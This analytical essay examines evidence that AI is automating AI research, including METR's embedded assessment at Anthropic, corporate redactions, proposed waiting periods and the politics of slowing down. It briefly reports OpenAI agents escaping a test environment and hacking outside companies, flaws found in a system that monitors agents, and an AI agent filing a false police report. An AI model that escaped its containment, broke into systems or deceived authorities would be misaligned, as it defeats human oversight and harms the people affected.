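For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Because they were speaking anonymously, their concern suggests that talk of self-improving AI may not be only marketing.

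All the interviews took place before OpenAI announced its targets, so nobody was reacting to them. The interviews can't show whether OpenAI had an automated research intern a year later, but they do suggest that the worry is sincere, because an anonymous interview does little to raise an employer's share price.

Anonymity doesn't remove every bias, however, because people who have become rich from a technology may sincerely overestimate it. In a recent sale, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The New Republic. That is an average of about $11 million per person.

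The researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company researchers may know more because they see models before the public does. But people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs at these companies, and the interviews can't separate the two explanations.

The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed to talk. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. So "20 out of 25" is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a legislator can't infer from it what most AI researchers think.

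The interviews also suggest that a company might exaggerate the abilities of a mediocre system but keep quiet about an excellent one. Of the 20 people with a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release. People mentioned the advantage of keeping such models from competitors in twelve interviews, and financial pressure to release them in ten. One start-up founder pointed out that the laboratories have to raise billions every year and need to show investors growing revenue.

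### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who can see unreleased models and internal records could catch both kinds of error. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

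By then METR had spent two months inside the company measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also examined benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

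METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark showed a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

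This is much closer to a measure of overall progress than lines of code or hours of running time. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, tried to work out what it meant for individual researchers. If better algorithms alone are making overall progress twice as fast, algorithms themselves must be improving about two to three times as fast, because computing power is still growing at its old rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so

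$$\text{labour speedup} \approx (2\text{ to }3)^2 = 4\text{ to }9$$

Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff had informally estimated a speedup of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since Cotra stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

METR's findings support the general idea of an AI research intern, though they concern a different company from OpenAI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. OpenAI's definition of an intern does not require that kind of autonomy.

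The evaluators also found that Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

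Here the company played down its progress, which is the opposite of exaggerating it as a sales pitch. A company that has promised to watch for a threshold has reasons not to announce crossing it.

METR had already shown that it could disagree with Anthropic's reasoning. When it reviewed the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

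### What evaluators can't show the public

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

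In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), head of the company's UK and Irish operations, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A confidential briefing for legislators would be a sensible compromise, since competitors would not see it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to obtain the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company for it.

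Control over access can also limit which questions an evaluator answers. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It worked from the company's records and interviews, so a serious error in those records could have carried over into its estimate.

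OpenAI has similar arrangements. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each assess part of its work. They publish independently, but OpenAI agrees the scope with them, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays. Such access can produce unwelcome results. In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

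An embedded assessor could also test the intern claim. It could choose a few dozen research tasks that would take a skilled person two or three days, set the standard for success in advance, and count how many OpenAI's agents completed and how often a person had to step in. If it published only those two results, legislators would learn most of what they need to know, and competitors would not learn how the agents worked.

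### What outsiders have at stake

Outside evaluators have interests too. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. One team member was offered a job by Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to change its conclusions.

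Public money makes evaluators less dependent on the companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded an earlier interview study by Epoch AI, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and several AISI staff worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But governments have their own interests. AISI also works with Anthropic on the safety of Anthropic's models, and a government that wants AI companies to invest may not welcome a report that drives them away.

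Outsiders can also gain from what they claim. An organisation that studies the dangers of AI will probably find donors and readers more easily when the dangers look serious, and a prominent sceptic can build a career on doubting them. Readers deciding which results to trust will learn more from checking whether a source has published results that didn't suit it, and whether it chose its tests before it knew the answers, than from its funding alone. Epoch AI, for example, published Owen's discouraging results even though it has built much of its reputation on tracking how fast AI is advancing.

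The reaction to METR's assessment suggests that outside confirmation matters even to people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz reported that the assessment had led many of them to expect faster progress, although the developers had been saying much the same for months. He thought they should have believed the companies earlier. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

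Some of those people were responding to new data as well as to a more trusted source, because METR had included scores from models that Anthropic had not released. These scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's publications, to 1.9. That is a fairly small change, so much of the reaction probably came from someone other than Anthropic having looked at the records.

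## Whether outside warnings lead anyone to act sooner

METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people who follow AI closely to expect faster progress, but people don't necessarily act on what they expect. An official can be sure that companies will soon automate AI research and still put off acting until next year because the budget is more pressing, nobody has drafted a bill, or the companies seem to be handling it.

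Let $p$ be the probability an official gives to automated research arriving soon. If it does, a year's delay would do extra harm $D$. Acting this year instead of next costs $C$, which includes money, political favours and the risk of regulating the wrong thing. The official does better by acting now only if

$$pD > C$$

If $C$ and $D$ are both 10, the independent expert who raised the legislator's belief from 34 to 61 per cent raised the left side from 3.4 to 6.1, so the legislator still waits. Even 95 per cent confidence would not be enough. But at 61 per cent, the legislator would act if someone showed that a year's delay would do twice as much harm, because the left side would rise to 12.2. A ready-made bill that made acting easier and so lowered $C$ to 5 would also be enough.

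Outsiders can create urgency without making the developers' claims more believable. They may help more by explaining what would go wrong, exactly what officials should do, and what officials would lose by waiting.

### What an announced date does

OpenAI's target of March 2028 gives officials a deadline to plan against. Suppose Congress needs a year to pass a law, and an agency needs another year to hire staff and write the rules. To be ready on time, they would have had to start by March 2026. If they start in January 2027, they would finish ten months late. The Congress elected in November 2026 sits until January 2029, so its members can't leave the problem to their successors.

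But a public target date can also make automated AI research look routine. A company that sets a goal, reports its progress and announces that it met the first target on time seems to have things under control. OpenAI met its September 2026 target for an automated research intern without an obvious disaster, so an official might now think of the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as another product launch. They might also assume that nothing dangerous can happen before then, although AI agents had already broken into outside companies in the summer of 2026.

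### Disclosures before the July letter

Outsiders called for restraint long before most companies did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how founders and chief scientists of AI companies were increasingly taking up a campaign once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

The Trump administration took on a new role as gatekeeper for the AI industry shortly after Anthropic itself warned, on 7 April, about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, which is a weaker demand than the slowdown in the headline.

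On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He had been warning about superhuman AI since 2015 and probably didn't need outsiders to tell him that AI could be dangerous, but it took an accident at his own company to make him pause training and talk publicly about pacing development.

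A week later, company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, according to its website. The signatories warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They gave no date for this, and they asked only for the tools to pace development, without asking anyone to slow down yet.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers at two rival companies might each be willing to slow down but assume that the other would refuse. They have less reason to assume this if both have signed a public letter. Clark, in issue 467 of his newsletter *Import AI*, called such statements an "essential prerequisite"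 for dealing with a problem that companies and governments can only solve together.

An outsider, such as a professor, can warn that companies should slow down together but can't show that OpenAI's chief scientist would welcome a joint slowdown.

### Outsiders turn the letter into proposals

The employees had left open what pacing would mean in practice, and outsiders quickly began to propose answers. On 5 August the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of ideas for US regulation that its staff had spent most of a week working out and that it called tentative. In AI 2040, which the group had recently published, countries reach an agreement before the United States passes serious rules of its own. The group now suggested that it might be better to start with US rules and expand from there.

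The Institute for Progress, a think tank, produced a longer answer with 23 recommendations. It noted that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims, and tried to assess them. Like the developers, it found stronger evidence of progress in engineering than in judgement. METR predicted in a simple forecast that more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032, about four years after OpenAI's target. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's measure of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration. The think tank still concluded that the government should prepare.

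Its recommendations were much more specific than the letter's. Congress would give CAISI, the government's AI standards and testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Companies would have to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research. Government and industry would build a data centre whose use others could verify, because countries are unlikely to agree to limits they can't check. The government would set thresholds for especially risky research and encourage companies that crossed one to move chips and staff to safety work or useful products.

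The think tank chose measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the danger turned out to be small. This lowers the cost of acting, $C$, so an official who is only 30 per cent convinced might still support them. Two of its researchers, Fist and Khan, also argued for acting early because frightened politicians may pass crude laws if serious harm comes before governments have prepared. Their example was a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would block useful applications along with risky research. This argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control.

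One reader of their article noticed that its recommendation to extend the American lead in AI seems to require companies to keep advancing the capabilities that pacing is meant to restrain. Stricter chip export controls could extend the lead without faster research at home, but the article also recommends more electricity and data centres for American companies.

Insiders made pacing a prominent issue in July, and outsiders gave legislators something specific to vote on, but it still needed the legislators' support. Congress had not yet regulated AI by mid-November, the Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

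### September's calls to slow down

On 8 September, two days after Pachocki said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving. According to Axios, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best.

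That week Amodei went further than the July letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first stated reason was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, which he could see for himself as the head of a frontier developer. Outside criticism may have influenced him over the years, but he didn't present the essay as a response to it.

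Amodei proposed that companies give evaluators access much like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic gave METR's staff this kind of access. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reported that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry, and he praised the government for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures slows AI development on its own.

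### A shorter deadline and a lawsuit

In November, outside groups acted first. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as their AI 2027 scenario had predicted for five months later.

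In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November, Jurkovic (2026) argued that if AI research accelerates dramatically in 2027, many attempts to prevent a catastrophe will succeed only if they lead to a pause or much slower development within six to twelve months. Jurkovic thought most people without a technical background who worked on AI safety were pursuing plans that would take longer, and that they should instead press the companies directly or lobby California's government. Jurkovic considered lobbying Congress or the president worthwhile mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack.

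Kokotajlo and his colleagues had warned about automated research for years, and METR's figure made them expect it sooner. This is good evidence that an outside measurement can make a danger seem more urgent to people who already believe in it. But Kokotajlo's group had fewer competing priorities than a legislator does, and Jurkovic evidently didn't expect the same figure to prompt Washington to act.

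The day before Jurkovic's post, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, relies heavily on company leaders' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

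The groups wrote, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and said that science and independent experts supported the companies' claims. The groups also listed incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

The groups cited insiders' warnings to support a demand that no frontier developer had made. A company can question a professor's expertise more easily than its own chief executive's. The experts and incidents also make it harder for a company to dismiss its executives' warnings as careless remarks or marketing. The court will still have to decide whether any of this amounts to unfair competition under California law.

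The lawsuit could also discourage honest warnings from executives. If plaintiffs can use an executive's estimate of the risk of disaster to seek a halt to the company's work, the company's lawyers will probably advise the executive to stop giving estimates. Outside warnings would then matter more, because fewer warnings would come from inside the company.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. No incident had forced the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

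Amodei also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing by government or licensed auditors, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

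He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff could keep improving their methods while they waited to start the training run.

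Both men could be right. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is half its lead, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also leaves out the six extra weeks of security and alignment work Anthropic wanted, which could make this particular model safer.

The waiting periods would do more, especially if every company observed them. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

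| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. The estimates assume companies apply the wait to every new model, and Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume it starts in January 2027. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because each model helps build the next, so the delays accumulate. But during the wait, companies can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

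In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. These forecasts depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days is unreliable. They are still useful to a legislator who hears "very substantial" and concludes that Anthropic has dealt with the problem. Outsiders had checked how much time the company's measures would gain and published their estimate within two days.

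Outsiders may also have come up with the waiting period before Amodei adopted it. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project had discussed limiting the models that companies use for AI research, and Amodei called the idea "a promising proposal". He could have got it from them, his own staff or someone else. Lifland supported much of Amodei's plan but thought getting the risk really low would take many years of slower progress. He wanted companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiated with China.

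### "We can't pause"

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected such proposals in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios quoted him as saying. He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent could accept every warning about automated research and still hold this view. In terms of the inequality, he thinks the downside of acting is enormous, because a slower America might lose to China. A more frightening account of the danger could strengthen his argument, since a technology that powerful would be worse in a rival's hands. To persuade him, an outsider has to show that slowing down would be less harmful than he fears.

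Parrack (2026) tried to prompt earlier action in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* The United States is only a few months ahead in AI research but has about nine times China's computing power, a lead of several years. American companies could use less of that power for research and more to run the models they already have. China might then catch up in research but would still have far fewer chips to run its models.

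The argument depends on how quickly better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a two-year lead in algorithms would cancel out a ninefold disadvantage in computing power. At today's pace, China would probably take a long time to get that far ahead. If automated research compressed two years of progress into a few months, China could gain that lead before American companies responded. Parrack's case is therefore strongest for a slowdown that begins before anyone has automated research and that American companies can end quickly if China surges ahead.

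Another reply, in the AI Futures Project's August proposals, is that slower progress in American models would leave Chinese companies less to copy, since they learn from those models by distilling them and could steal their weights. This would help only as long as Chinese companies depend on American work, and their open-weight models have been catching up.

The government did respond to the danger in other ways. In October Bessent said that companies had to take responsibility for the risks they created, and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (*Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Stan, 2026). In November he described a dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment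 to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

His complaint about alarmism without solutions is fair to the July letter, whose signatories left the solutions for others to develop, but much less fair to the Institute for Progress, which also recommended using the dialogue with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

Trump had reasons besides China to resist. He wanted as little regulation as possible, and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The stock market is another reason for his reluctance. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American market was tied to expectations about AI. A president who supported a slowdown might have to explain the resulting losses to voters.

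Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals also got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was part of that. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, distrusted the companies for the opposite reason, pointing to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Outsiders can compare a company's statements about regulation with its lobbying, a comparison its own executives are unlikely to volunteer.

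### Alarms that wear out

Repeated warnings can become less persuasive, especially if they include dates. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group of forecasters is reliable. Reliable forecasters' predictions fail 40 per cent of the time and unreliable ones' 80 per cent, so each failed prediction halves the official's odds that the group is reliable. The official's estimate of the chance that it is reliable falls to 33 per cent after one failure and 20 per cent after two.

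The AI Futures Project runs this risk. Its scenario had companies automating AI research in 2027. Its members later expected this to take longer, then returned to 2027 in November 2026. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but an official who notices only the changing dates may stop listening. Jurkovic's deadline has a similar problem. If a year passes without a disaster, many people will think the warning was wrong, although Jurkovic said only that by then it might be too late to prevent one.

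Outsiders can reduce this problem by giving warnings that people can check soon, such as that agents will complete a certain kind of research without help by June. They can also say in advance what would make them less worried. A campaign group that needs donations may find this difficult, but readers who have seen it admit that a warning was wrong have more reason to listen to the next one.

### What polls can and can't show

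A poll in which most people say AI is developing too fast doesn't show why they think so. They could be thinking of a professor's warning, the Hugging Face hack, Amodei's essay, their own jobs or a nearby data centre. People who hold this opinion also won't necessarily choose a candidate because of it.

The Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, and some of them wanted to regulate AI. Their win could make AI legislation more likely, but it doesn't show that warnings about AI changed votes, because voters had many other reasons to support Democrats.

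An experiment could isolate the effect of a message's source. Researchers would show two randomly assigned groups the same message about automated AI research, attributed to a company executive for one group and to an independent professor for the other. A third group would read the executive's statement followed by the professor's agreement. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much the professor's agreement adds. The researchers should ask readers both whether they believe the message and whether they want the government to act this year.

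Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of five percentage points in support for immediate action. This assumes that about half of one group supports it, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of that size. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but Congress has only 535 voting members, so they would have to accept less precise results or test congressional staff as well.
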